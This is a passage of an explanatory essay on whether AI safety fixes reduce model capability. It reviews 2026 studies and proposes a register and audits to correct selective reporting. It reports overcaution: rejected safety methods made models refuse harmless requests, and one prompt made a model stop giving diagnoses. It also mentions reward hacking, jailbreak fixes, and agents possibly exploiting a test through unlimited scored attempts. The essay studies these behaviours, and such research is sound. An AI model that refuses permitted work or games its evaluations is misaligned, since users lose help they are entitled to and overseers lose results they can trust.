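Jia, Shao and colleagues were more positive about OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which uses another defence called Instruction Hierarchy. They judged that the model had kept its usefulness, with scores of 0.71 and 0.73 on the same tests. This only weakly supports OpenAI's claim that the defence preserved usefulness, because they had no version of GPT-4o mini without the defence for comparison. The model could have lost several points and still scored well.

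### From small models to a production model

Most published safety fixes come from small models, which are cheap to train, so it matters whether the results carry over to the models companies sell. Anthropic tested this in an April 2026 experiment in which nine AI agents searched for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. This problem resembles people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

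Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the performance gap recovered:

(new method's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (score with correct labels − weak teacher's score)

On a test of which chat answers people prefer, the agents' best method recovered 97% of the gap between the teacher's score and the score the strong model would get with correct labels. Two researchers who spent a week tuning older methods had recovered 23%. If the teacher scored 60% and the strong model would score 80% with correct labels, recovering 97% of the gap would mean a score of 79.4%.

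In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents could submit unlimited attempts for scoring, so their best result might partly reflect luck or tricks specific to that test. Anthropic therefore tried the top two methods on other tasks. The best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in programming. The second recovered 75% in mathematics but worsened performance in programming.

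The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, using Anthropic's own training systems. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes the method as the agents' most effective, which would be the one that recovered 97%, but the technical account by Wen and colleagues names a different method, which had recovered 78%. The technical account is more likely to be right because it is more specific. If it is right, the 97% method may never have been tested on a production model.

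The gains of 97% and 78% can't be compared directly with the gain of 0.5, because the percentages are shares of a gap between two models and the 0.5 is a number of points on a test. The experiment also didn't measure safety and capability separately, so it didn't test for joint gains. It does show that a method can work very well on small models and make no detectable difference to a large one. Wen and colleagues think this happened because their method relied on Sonnet 4's preferences between pairs of answers, and their simple way of asking for these gave too weak a signal. They tried only one method, so a better attempt might have worked.

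Bai and colleagues found that RLHF reduced the capability of small models but not of large ones, so a capability loss in a small model is also weak evidence of one in a production model.

Safety gains transferred better in Anthropic's later study of ten kinds of misbehaviour. In the web version of that study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner report that the agents' best methods still improved safety in models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, they had agents search directly on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 instead of transferring a method from a small model. After about 60 hours, the agents' training data had brought its alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Searching directly on the large model avoids the transfer problem, but each attempt costs more.

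The capability results from the small models warrant more caution. All ten winning methods passed the check for significant losses, but all ten lowered scores on an instruction-following test, five of them by 9.5 to 12.0 points. With only 200 prompts, a method would fail the check only if its loss exceeded roughly 11 to 13 points.

Any one of these losses could be noise, but all ten scores fell. If the methods had no effect on instruction following, and each score was equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,024. The real chance is higher because the ten cases share the same prompts and some share a starting model. Even so, the consistent direction suggests that several of these methods did reduce capability, which checking each method separately would have missed.

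## What studies show when they report a whole set of comparisons

Readers can see the ten declines in instruction following only because Chen and colleagues published that score for every winning method. A study that names its fixes and models and then reports every result is less prone to selection bias than a collection of success stories, because the researchers can't leave out the comparisons that went badly.

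Even when studies report all their comparisons, someone still chooses which studies to run and which to publish. Suppose many teams each test a fix on four models, and each test independently has a 20% chance of showing a joint gain. If the teams published only their gains, 100% of published results would be joint gains. If each team published all four results, but only when at least one was a gain, about 59% of the studies would appear, and joint gains would make up 0.20 ÷ 0.59, or about 34%, of the results in them. That is much closer to the true rate of 20%, but still too high.

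Four studies from 2026 come reasonably close to reporting a full set.

### Safety data at different points in pretraining

During pretraining, the main stage of training, a model learns to predict a huge body of text. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and varied when the safety measures began. They rewrote harmful web pages to explain why the content was dangerous, and added examples of a model refusing harmful requests. In one version they also marked harmful text with a special tag.

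They started these measures at the beginning, after 20% of the training text or after 60%. Until then, the models saw only safe text. A fourth model saw only safe text throughout, and the table shows how the other three compared with it:

| Test | Safe text only (%) | From the start (points) | After 20% (points) | After 60% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 42.9 | 0.0 | +0.6 | −1.1 |
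| CommonsenseQA | 21.6 | −1.9 | +1.3 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 4.9 | +2.5 | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 42.8 | −0.2 | −3.0 | −1.2 |
| PIQA (physical reasoning) | 75.1 | +1.5 | +0.9 | 0.0 |
| TriviaQA | 6.0 | +6.7 | +4.0 | −0.2 |
| Winogrande (pronouns) | 59.4 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −1.4 |
| Average | 36.1 | +1.1 | +0.6 | −0.5 |

Sam and colleagues conclude that the safety measures reduce capability only slightly and that starting them early may even improve it. Most of the benefit comes from TriviaQA, and without it, starting at the beginning raises the average by only 0.2 points. They credit the improvement to the quality of the rewritten text, but rewriting harmful pages may also keep facts that are missing when a model is trained only on safe text. The CommonsenseQA results are almost uninformative, because each question has five answers and a model that guessed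 would score 20%. The published scores also have no error margins.

A bigger problem is that the comparison doesn't include a model trained on ordinary, unfiltered text. The study can therefore show whether rewriting harmful pages is better than discarding them, but not how much either reduces capability compared with doing nothing. Tice and colleagues made that kind of comparison for a different pretraining fix and found a loss of 2 to 4 points.

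The best starting point for capability was not always the best for safety. With ordinary sampling, the models that started after 20% or 60% were the safest straight after pretraining, and the safe-only model was the least safe. The researchers also tried SafeBeam, which considers several possible continuations and discards those most likely to lead to the harmful tag. With SafeBeam, the models that started at the beginning were the safest but refused harmless requests slightly more often. Models that started earlier were also trained on more safety data in total, so timing may not explain all of these differences.

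### The same prompt on different models

Changing a prompt takes much less effort than retraining a model, so researchers can easily try the same safety fix on several models. *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses 570 simulated jobs to test whether AI agents plan safely when they use software tools over many steps. One fix it tested added descriptions of common attacks to the agent's instructions.

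They then checked whether this prompt got in the way of harmless work. They gave four open models 56 harmless versions of their own tasks and 20 tasks from another benchmark, MCP-Bench. The task counts below follow from the published percentages:

| Model | Tasks completed out of 56, without → with the prompt | MCP-Bench score, without → with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17 → 12 | 0.469 → 0.441 |
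| Llama-3.1-70B | 32 → 29 | 0.585 → 0.570 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25 → 25 | 0.547 → 0.563 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34 → 36 | 0.652 → 0.642 |

Both Llama models did worse on both sets of tasks. Qwen3-8B improved only on MCP-Bench and Qwen3-32B only on the 56 tasks. Chen, Hu and colleagues reported no consistent loss across models, which is fair, although the total number of completed tasks fell from 108 to 102.

Even the largest change, five fewer tasks, could be luck. If only five tasks changed outcome, and each was equally likely to go either way, all five would go the same way about 6% of the time. A net change this large would be more likely if other tasks had also changed in both directions and cancelled out.

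It is also unclear whether the prompt made these four models safer. The paper reports limited benefits for weaker models, and these four had the lowest safety rates of the 13 agents in the main test. They behaved safely in about 3% to 6% of the runs the judge could classify. If the prompt didn't improve their safety, none of these results is a joint gain or a trade-off fix.

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) found much larger differences between commercial models. The study tested a prompt for medical questions instructing the model to list the evidence it had and lacked, judge whether what it had was enough, and avoid a definite diagnosis or treatment if it wasn't.

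Afrasyab specified the main outcome in advance as the share of answers that GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, judged dangerously overconfident. Each of the four models answered the same 300 questions with an ordinary prompt and with the safety prompt. A separate test measured how often the models reached the correct diagnosis when the case contained enough information.

| Model | Overconfident answers, ordinary prompt | Overconfident answers, safety prompt | Change in correct diagnoses (points) |
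|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 27.0% | −2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% | 15.3% | −7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0% | 5.7% | −10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7% | 50.7% | −58 |

All four models gave fewer overconfident answers and fewer correct diagnoses. GPT-5.5's share of correct diagnoses barely fell, but Gemini's dropped from 75% to 17%, mainly because it began declining to give a diagnosis.

The study's overall figure, a 30-point fall in correct diagnoses, overstates the typical loss. The four models' losses average only 19 points, so Gemini must have accounted for between 40% and 50% of the 330 cases. The other models would then have had roughly 55 to 65 cases each, and GPT-5.5's loss could be a single diagnosis.

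The safety gain and the accuracy loss also came from different kinds of question. On complete cases, which Afrasyab used to measure diagnostic accuracy, the prompt reduced overconfident answers by only 6.7 points, a drop that could be due to chance. How well the prompt would work in a hospital therefore depends on how often doctors leave out something important. Afrasyab subtracts the accuracy loss from the safety gain to estimate the prompt's value for each model, but the result is hard to interpret because the two percentages were measured on different questions.

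The study's main strength is its control prompts, which separate the effect of the safety prompt's four headings from the effect of its instruction to hold back. One control kept the headings but left out the instruction. In a matched set of 480 answers per prompt, overconfident answers fell from 46.7% with the ordinary prompt to 37.7% with the headings alone and 22.9% with the full safety prompt. The headings therefore account for 9.0 points of the 23.8-point improvement, and the instruction accounts for the other 14.8. Another control combined the headings with an order to commit to an answer, and the rate rose to 79.8%, so the judge wasn't simply rewarding the headings.

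Afrasyab measured accuracy only for the ordinary prompt and the full safety prompt, so the study can't show whether the headings alone made the models somewhat safer with a smaller drop in diagnostic accuracy.

The safety outcome was specified in advance, but the size of the improvement still depended on which AI judge scored the answers. It was 24.7 points with the first judge and 13.1 when a second scored the same answers. Diagnostic accuracy was only a secondary outcome. A single AI judge scored it and no clinician checked the results, so Afrasyab calls the accuracy losses provisional. Afrasyab built the matched set after an earlier analysis in which the two prompts had mostly been tested on different questions, and had therefore seen some of the data before settling on the final design.

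### When capability is only a pass mark

Chen and colleagues' study of ten kinds of misbehaviour was much larger, but it treated capability as a constraint. The AI agents tried to raise safety scores without causing a statistically clear loss on general knowledge, school mathematics or instruction following. The paper gives capability results for the ten winning methods. It plots the rejected methods on a chart but doesn't list each one's effect on capability.

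The general-knowledge score stayed level or rose with eight of the ten winning fixes, and the mathematics score did so with seven. The instruction-following score fell with all ten. The winning fix for reward hacking lowered the mathematics score by 10.0 points, and the one for social bias lowered it by 5.0. Half of the 30 scores fell, but none of these falls counts as a loss under the study's own rule.

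Anthropic wrote in its public summary that Claude had found fixes for all ten failures "without degrading capabilities". Chen and colleagues wrote more cautiously in the paper's appendix that the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged". Anthropic did warn in the summary that the accepted methods may have damaged abilities that nobody measured. But a reader who relied on the summary's main claim would record ten fixes with no loss of capability and miss the declines that the researchers did measure.

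Two further experiments in the paper give a better idea of what happened to the rejected methods. Twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of unsafe behaviour at once in GLM-4-32B, and another twelve did the same with Qwen2.5-72B. Each attempt received a score:

score = (k ÷ 10) × G

Here k is the number of behaviours that improved. For each of these, the attempt closed some percentage of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one, and G is the geometric mean of those percentages. An attempt that closed 20% of the gap on all ten behaviours would score 20, as would one that closed 40% on five and left the other five unchanged.

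As well as the capability tests, these experiments had a check for over-refusal. Most of the rejected attempts failed it:

| | GLM-4-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts with a score | 340 | 227 |
| Passed every check | 267 | 137 |
| Rejected | 73 | 90 |
| Rejected at least partly for over-refusal | 69 | 84 |
| Best score among those that passed | 21.61 | 38.66 |
| Best score among those rejected | 48.02 | 54.42 |

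In both experiments, every attempt that beat the winner on safety made the model refuse more harmless requests. On Qwen2.5-72B, the four highest-scoring attempts also made the model clearly worse at school mathematics. Someone who saw only the two winners might think that large safety gains have no downsides, because the rules had already removed the attempts that improved safety more but made the model worse in other ways.

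A smaller experiment on jailbreaks had a similar result. Methods that failed the over-refusal check closed 80.1% of the safety gap on one benchmark, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. In the most extreme case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

The over-refusal check was very strict, though. A judge rated each conversation from 1, for no unjustified refusal, to 10, for refusing something plainly harmless. The original Qwen2.5-72B averaged 1.002, and one attempt failed with an average of 1.034, a change most users would never notice. A method could lose 10 points on instruction following and still pass, so the checks' strictness had little to do with how much a change would matter to users.

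The rejections also don't show what share of effective safety fixes reduce capability, because some attempts made certain behaviours worse and only 116 of the 340 attempts on GLM-4-32B improved all ten. The agents also knew the rules, so they would probably have tried different methods under different rules.

### Gains and losses side by side

The next table sorts the capability results from the four studies. Only Chen and colleagues set a formal margin. For the pretraining study and the two sets of agent tasks, changes of up to one point count as no clear change. For the medical prompt, the table follows Afrasyab, who describes GPT-5.5's 2-point loss as near zero.

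| What the researchers compared | Gains | No clear change | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three start times for safety data, average of seven tests | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Attack-warning prompt on four models, 56 tasks | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Attack-warning prompt on four models, MCP-Bench | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Medical prompt on four models, correct diagnoses | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Ten winning methods, three capability tests each | not counted | 30, including any gains | 0, by rule |
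| 340 attempts on GLM-4-32B, over-refusal only | not counted | 271, including any gains | 69 |
| 227 attempts on Qwen2.5-72B, over-refusal only | not counted | 143, including any gains | 84 |

Projects that release a model after each training stage offer another kind of complete comparison. But the table leaves out Zahraei and colleagues' stage-by-stage results for OLMo-32B because those results don't isolate the effect of a safety fix.

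Adding up the columns to get one rate would be a mistake, because 567 of the table's 612 comparisons are attempts by AI agents on just two models, and the total would mostly describe those two experiments. The other studies count different things as a comparison, such as a start time, a model or one test of one method. The tests range from trivia to medical diagnosis, and a one-point change doesn't mean the same thing on each. Some of the fixes, such as the attack-warning prompt on weak models, may not have improved safety.

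The table is more useful for showing how much a fix's effect can vary. The same medical prompt lowered accuracy by 2 points on one model and 58 on another. The same attack-warning prompt seemed to help Qwen3-32B on one set of tasks and hurt it slightly on another. A company that tried the medical prompt only on GPT-5.5 could honestly report that it barely reduced accuracy, and a reader who then used it with Gemini 3.5 Flash would get a very different result. A published gain in both safety and capability is therefore weak evidence about how the same fix would affect another model, even when the original report is accurate.

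Little of this evidence concerns the most advanced models. Sam and colleagues used models with 1.7 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues found their ten winning methods on models with 2 to 7 billion. Chen, Hu and colleagues tested the safety of commercial models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but measured the prompt's effect on harmless work only in open models with up to 70 billion parameters.

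Afrasyab measured capability in recent commercial models, though companies have since released stronger ones. The fix was a prompt, but developers make many safety fixes through training, which could have quite different effects. The closest test of training on a frontier model is Chen and colleagues' trial on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. They rejected attempts that had clear side effects, but they reported an alignment score and no capability scores for the winning attempt. So none of the four studies shows how a change to safety training affected a frontier model's capability.

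## How an unbiased estimate could be made

Even studies that report every comparison may be a biased selection, so an unbiased estimate of how often safety fixes also improve capability requires a list of fixes drawn up before anyone knows the results. Psychology and medicine already have similar lists.

### What other fields learned

With a registered report, a journal reviews a study's plan and agrees to publish the study before the researchers collect any data, so the result can't affect the decision. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) reports that Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found positive results in 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers and 44% of 71 registered reports.

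Selection probably explains much of that gap, but the two groups differ in other ways. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, suggests that researchers may save registered reports for ideas they doubt, since the journal will publish the result even if the idea fails, and that the format may attract more careful researchers. Scheel's team also looked only at the first hypothesis in each paper, and researchers may put their successes first in ordinary papers.

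O'Mahony made a closer comparison, matching each registered report with two ordinary papers from the same journal and period and counting every hypothesis. On average, the evidence at least partly supported 46% of the hypotheses in registered reports and 78% of those in ordinary papers. This gap is smaller but still large. But matching can't remove the effect of researchers choosing the format, and a voluntary register of safety fixes would have the same weakness.

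Research on antidepressants avoids this problem because the same trials appear in two records. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA receives the plans in advance, so the company can't hide a trial or change what it was meant to measure. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, compared the FDA's files with the medical journals, updating a study from 2008:

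| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Positive trials that journals reported accurately | 36 of 37 | 15 of 15 |
| Other trials that journals reported accurately | 4 of 37 | 7 of 15 |
| Effect size in the journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Effect size in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |

The effect size is the difference between drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. In the journals, the older drugs looked about a third more effective than they were, and the newer ones about a fifth. The figure for the newer drugs is less certain because the inflation disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, although that restriction also favours successful results.

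These counts provide estimates of something close to the ratio of reporting chances in the odds formula. A positive trial was about 9 times as likely as any other trial to be published accurately for the older drugs, and about twice as likely for the newer ones. AI companies may report results more or less selectively than drug companies, but a ratio of 9 is possible in a commercial field.

The improvement followed new rules, including a 2007 law that made companies register their trials publicly. Turner and colleagues think the rules played a major role, but add that the bad publicity about antidepressants might have been enough on its own. Enforcement has been lax, with more than $5 billion in fines uncollected.

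Results can go missing even with a register. Companies never published six of the newer trials. Two more negative trials appeared only in a combined article, which used a different method of handling patients who dropped out and led with a significant result. A register therefore has to fix the method of analysis as well as record that the study exists. Turner and colleagues' list also covers only drugs that the FDA approved. A register limited to released AI models would similarly omit fixes that a company tried only on models it abandoned.

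Registration alone would not stop researchers from comparing their method with a weak baseline. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 82 papers that used machine learning to solve equations about fluids and compared its speed with that of a standard method. In 76 of them (93%), the researchers claimed to have beaten the standard method, but 60 of those 76 (79%) used a weak baseline. Some compared a fast, rough answer with a slow, precise one, even though the standard method also runs faster when less precision is required. Others chose an inefficient standard method.

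McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons, mostly from highly cited papers, with stronger baselines, and the standard method won seven. Registering these comparisons in advance would not have made them fair, so a register also needs rules about baselines. For safety fixes, those rules must cover the model without the fix as well as any rival fixes, because a badly trained control could make almost any fix appear to improve both safety and capability.

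### A register of safety fixes

The developer would record each fix before testing it, because waiting until the result is written up would be too late. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) reports that, in a study of a known set of social-science experiments, researchers were 60 percentage points more likely to write up strong results than null ones, so much of the selection happened before any journal was involved.

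An entry might look like this for a monitor that catches cheating on programming tasks:

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Problem | the model copies published solutions |
| Fix | lower the reward when a monitor detects copying |
| Model | one named version |
| Safety measure | share of attempts that involve cheating, judged by outside reviewers |
| Capability measures | clean passes on new tasks; general knowledge; harmless requests answered |
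| Margin | 1 point on the average of the three capability measures |
| Control | same starting model and computation, without the monitor |
| Runs | three with the fix and three without |
| Decision | adopted or rejected, with the reason |

Each entry in the register covers one fix tried on one model for one problem. If entries record the problem and whether the fix was adopted, anyone can calculate the rates per attempt, per problem and per adopted fix. Near-copies of a fix need a shared label, or a developer who tests 50 small variations of one idea could outweigh everyone else.

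The control should receive as much training as the model with the fix. Otherwise, an improvement from extra training will look like an effect of the fix. If the fix adds new data, another control should train on the same data without the safety reward. The developer should publish that control's capability scores too, which OpenAI didn't do in its experiment with trait data.

Zhao and Lin (2026), in *DEPUTYBENCH*, show how to use a margin set in advance. They tested whether AI agents in simulated companies respect limits on what they may do, and wanted to check that irrelevant changes to the records, such as different names, did not affect the scores. They decided beforehand that the 90% interval for the average change across six models had to lie within 5 points of zero. The average score fell by 1.0 point, with an interval from −3.3 to +1.3, which met this requirement. Only one of the six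 models would have met it on its own, and another's score fell by 5.4 points.

With a one-point margin, a register could list a fix that improves safety as a joint gain if the whole interval for the change in capability lies above +1, a trade-off if the whole interval lies below −1, and unchanged if it lies between −1 and +1. Everything else would count as unresolved. Unlike Chen and colleagues' capability check, this rule gets stricter as a test gets noisier, because a wider interval makes it harder to claim that nothing changed.

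Someone other than the developer should then score the models, preferably without knowing which one has the fix. The scoring also needs testing. Zhao and Lin tested their scoring program on 284 cases designed to fool it. The original version got only 178 right, and a revised version got 266. An error rate as high as the original version's could easily make a trade-off look like a joint gain.

If a fix might reduce use, the developer could randomly assign some users to the version with the fix. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), written for experiments that measure how AI affects people's performance, recommends keeping the model version constant and watching for people in the control group who use AI anyway. Both precautions would apply here, since a user who dislikes the fix may open another account to avoid it.

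Finally, the developer would report every entry, including the fixes it gave up on. If it dropped a fix before measuring capability, the entry would stay in the register with its result marked as missing. Plans sometimes have to change, so Zhao and Lin list the changes they made to their analysis.

### How precise the tests must be

Many published comparisons are too small to sort fixes using a one-point margin. Suppose a model answers 80% of 500 questions correctly. The standard error, or typical error due to the choice of questions, is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500), or about 1.8 points. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores like this is √2 times as large, or about 2.5 points. The 95% interval for the difference extends about 5 points either way, so the comparison would often fail to detect a real gain of 3 points.

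Giving both models the same questions reduces the standard error of the difference between their scores, because most questions are easy for both or hard for both. If the two models have the same overall score and exactly one of them is right on 10% of 500 questions, the standard error falls to √(0.10 ÷ 500), or about 1.4 points. To show that capability had stayed within one point, using a 90% interval and assuming no measured change, the developer would need about 2,700 questions with paired scoring and 8,700 without it.

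Adding test questions doesn't remove the random variation between training runs. If runs with identical settings typically differ from their average by 1 point, comparing one run of each version adds an error of about 1.4 points. Training each version five times reduces this error to about 0.6 points. For a frontier model, these repeated runs would probably be the most expensive part of the register.

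### What a small audit could recover

A register helps only with future fixes. For fixes companies have already tried, someone could inspect a random sample of the unreported ones. In Worlds A and B, developers reported 20 of their 100 effective fixes, and 12 of those 20 were joint gains, so the true rate of joint gains could be anywhere from 12% to 92%.

Suppose an auditor picks 20 of the 80 unreported fixes at random. In World A, 8 of the 80 are joint gains, so the auditor would expect to find 2. Scaling up gives:

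12 + 80 × (2 ÷ 20) = 20 joint gains, or 20%

In World B, 48 of the 80 are joint gains, so the auditor would expect to find 12 and would estimate 12 + 80 × (12 ÷ 20) = 60, or 60%. Both estimates are right, although a sample of 20 involves some luck:

| What the auditor finds | Estimated joint-gain rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 joint gains among 20 (World A) | 20% | 13% to 37% |
| 12 joint gains among 20 (World B) | 60% | 41% to 77% |

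Because the intervals don't overlap, an auditor could use 20 well-chosen files to distinguish two scenarios that no number of published cases could tell apart. Five files would not be enough, because the intervals would overlap. An auditor who found no joint gains among the five would get an interval of 12% to 54%, and one who found three would get 24% to 88%.

Poor records would weaken the audit. If the developer had never measured capability for 5 of the 20 fixes in World A, anywhere from none to all of those 5 could be joint gains, and the estimate would range from 20% to 40% before allowing for sampling error. The auditor also needs a complete list to sample from. If World A's developers had left off another 50 attempts that improved safety but reduced capability, the true rate would be 20 out of 150, or 13%, but the audit would still estimate 20%.

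### Correcting the published record with statistics

Statisticians have tried to correct for missing studies without seeing them. The simplest tool is a funnel plot, which shows each study's estimate against its precision. Estimates from small studies should scatter more widely around the true value than those from large studies, forming a symmetrical funnel. If researchers leave small, disappointing studies unpublished, one side of the funnel will look empty.

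The antidepressant trials are a good test of funnel plots because the FDA's files include the trials that were never published. Trinquart, Chatellier and Ravaud (2012), in *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, drew a funnel plot for each of the 12 older drugs. None looked lopsided, even though 23 of the 74 trials were unpublished. A funnel plot can also look lopsided without any reporting bias. For example, small safety experiments often use small models, which may actually lose more capability than large ones.

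A selection model estimates how the chance of publication depends on the result. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) describes two ways to do this. One uses exact repetitions of published experiments. Without selection, a high result followed by a low one should be as common as the reverse. If the high-then-low pairs are ten times as common, high results must be ten times as likely to get published. The other compares precise studies with imprecise ones, assuming that precision is unrelated to the size of the true effect.

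Using data from large replication projects in psychology and experimental economics, Andrews and Kasy estimated that significant results were more than 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. They estimated a ratio of about 3 for studies finding that minimum wages reduce employment. For research on deworming programmes, they estimated that insignificant results were more likely to be published, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no selection.

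Neither method can show how many studies are missing, because halving every chance of publication would leave the mix of published results unchanged. But estimating the joint-gain rate requires only the relative chances. Compared with a trade-off, developers in World A are 15 times as likely to report a joint gain and 5 times as likely to report a fix that leaves capability unchanged. Dividing the published counts by these numbers gives 12 ÷ 15 = 0.8 for joint gains, 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2 for unchanged capability and 2 ÷ 1 = 2 for trade-offs. These add up to 4, so the estimated joint-gain rate is 0.8 ÷ 4 = 20%, which is the true rate.

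But the estimate depends heavily on the two published trade-offs. With the other counts unchanged, it would be 13% if four had become public and 40% if none had. The chance that none of World A's 50 trade-offs would become public is 13%. The calculation also assumes that somebody already knows the relative chances exactly.

Trinquart and colleagues' selection model had more to work with, since it covered 51 published trials with the same basic design. Its corrected effect sizes were still uneven:

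| Drug | Published trials | After correction | FDA's files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citalopram | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Venlafaxine | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Sertraline | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Fluoxetine | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

The correction worked well for citalopram and venlafaxine but removed less than half of the exaggeration for sertraline. It lowered the estimated effect of fluoxetine too much, even though companies had published all of that drug's trials. The researchers assumed that selection worked similarly for every drug, and they based the model partly on their own guesses about how likely trials were to be published.

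Models that correct for publication bias are much harder to apply to safety fixes. A filter for dangerous chemistry and a new reward for honest coding have no common true effect, and many reports give no error margins. Exact replications are rare. Andrews and Kasy warn that their replication method can fail if people publish replications only when they debunk the original, and many retests of safety fixes come from teams promoting a rival method. For now, these models are more useful for showing how much an estimate changes under different assumptions than for producing the estimate.

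### What the law requires

No law examined here requires developers to record the fixes they tried. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They don't have to list rejected fixes or test capability with and without each safeguard. They may remove trade secrets from what they publish if they keep the full version for five years, so the law already provides for records that are kept but not made public.

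The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, involves more reporting. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models send regulators a report on each model, including its risk evaluations and safety measures. Regulators could learn a lot from these reports about the fixes companies adopted, but the reports would still leave out the fixes they rejected. Both sets of rules also focus on very serious risks, so they would cover few fixes for everyday problems such as flattery.

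Researchers have proposed rules that come closer to a register. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) argue in *Reproducibility* that AI conferences and journals should require researchers to register their experiments in advance, which they say none did at the time. NeurIPS, a leading conference, held workshops on preregistration in 2020 and 2021, but few people submitted papers. Chauhan proposes databases of null results. Either idea would improve the research literature, but a conference has no power over a fix that a company never meant to publish.

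Regulators could get much closer to an unbiased estimate by extending a report they already receive. They could ask how many safety measures a developer tested and rejected for each model, along with any capability results. That would give an auditor a list to sample from, even if the public never saw it.

### Secrecy, cost and gaming

Companies would have reasonable objections to publishing failures. Lee mentions intellectual property, competition and the extra work as obstacles, and details of a failed defence could also help attackers.

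A confidential audit would address most concerns about secrecy. The auditor could read the company's records, check a random sample and publish only the counts, such as 2 joint gains among 20 unreported fixes, so competitors would learn nothing about how any fix works. A company with only a few fixes might still be easy to identify, so the auditor could combine several companies' results. The companies should agree to publication before the audit starts, as with a registered report, because otherwise they might release only the audits that make them look good.

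Cost is a harder problem, since training a frontier model several times to test one fix is unrealistic. But a developer doesn't need to test every fix this thoroughly. If it tried 500 fixes and ran the full comparison on a random 50, it could estimate a 20% joint-gain rate to within about 11 percentage points. The choice has to be random because developers would otherwise choose their most promising ideas. Changes to prompts and filters are much cheaper to test than changes to training, so a register could start with those.

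The most serious problem may be that developers could game the register. A developer could try a fix quietly and register it only if it looked good. Auditors could check for this by comparing the register with the company's computing records, which would show unregistered training runs, although small tests would be easier to hide. A developer could also enter one success as several. If 10 of 50 fixes were joint gains and the developer entered each of those 10 as three fixes, the rate would rise from 20% to 43%. An auditor would have to merge the duplicates, which takes judgement.

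A register could also change which fixes developers attempt. If a failed fix might embarrass a company or attract a regulator's attention, engineers may stick to fixes that are unlikely to reduce capability. The joint-gain rate would then rise even as developers gave up on some fixes that would have made their models much safer. Keeping individual failures confidential, and not penalising companies for them, would reduce this pressure.
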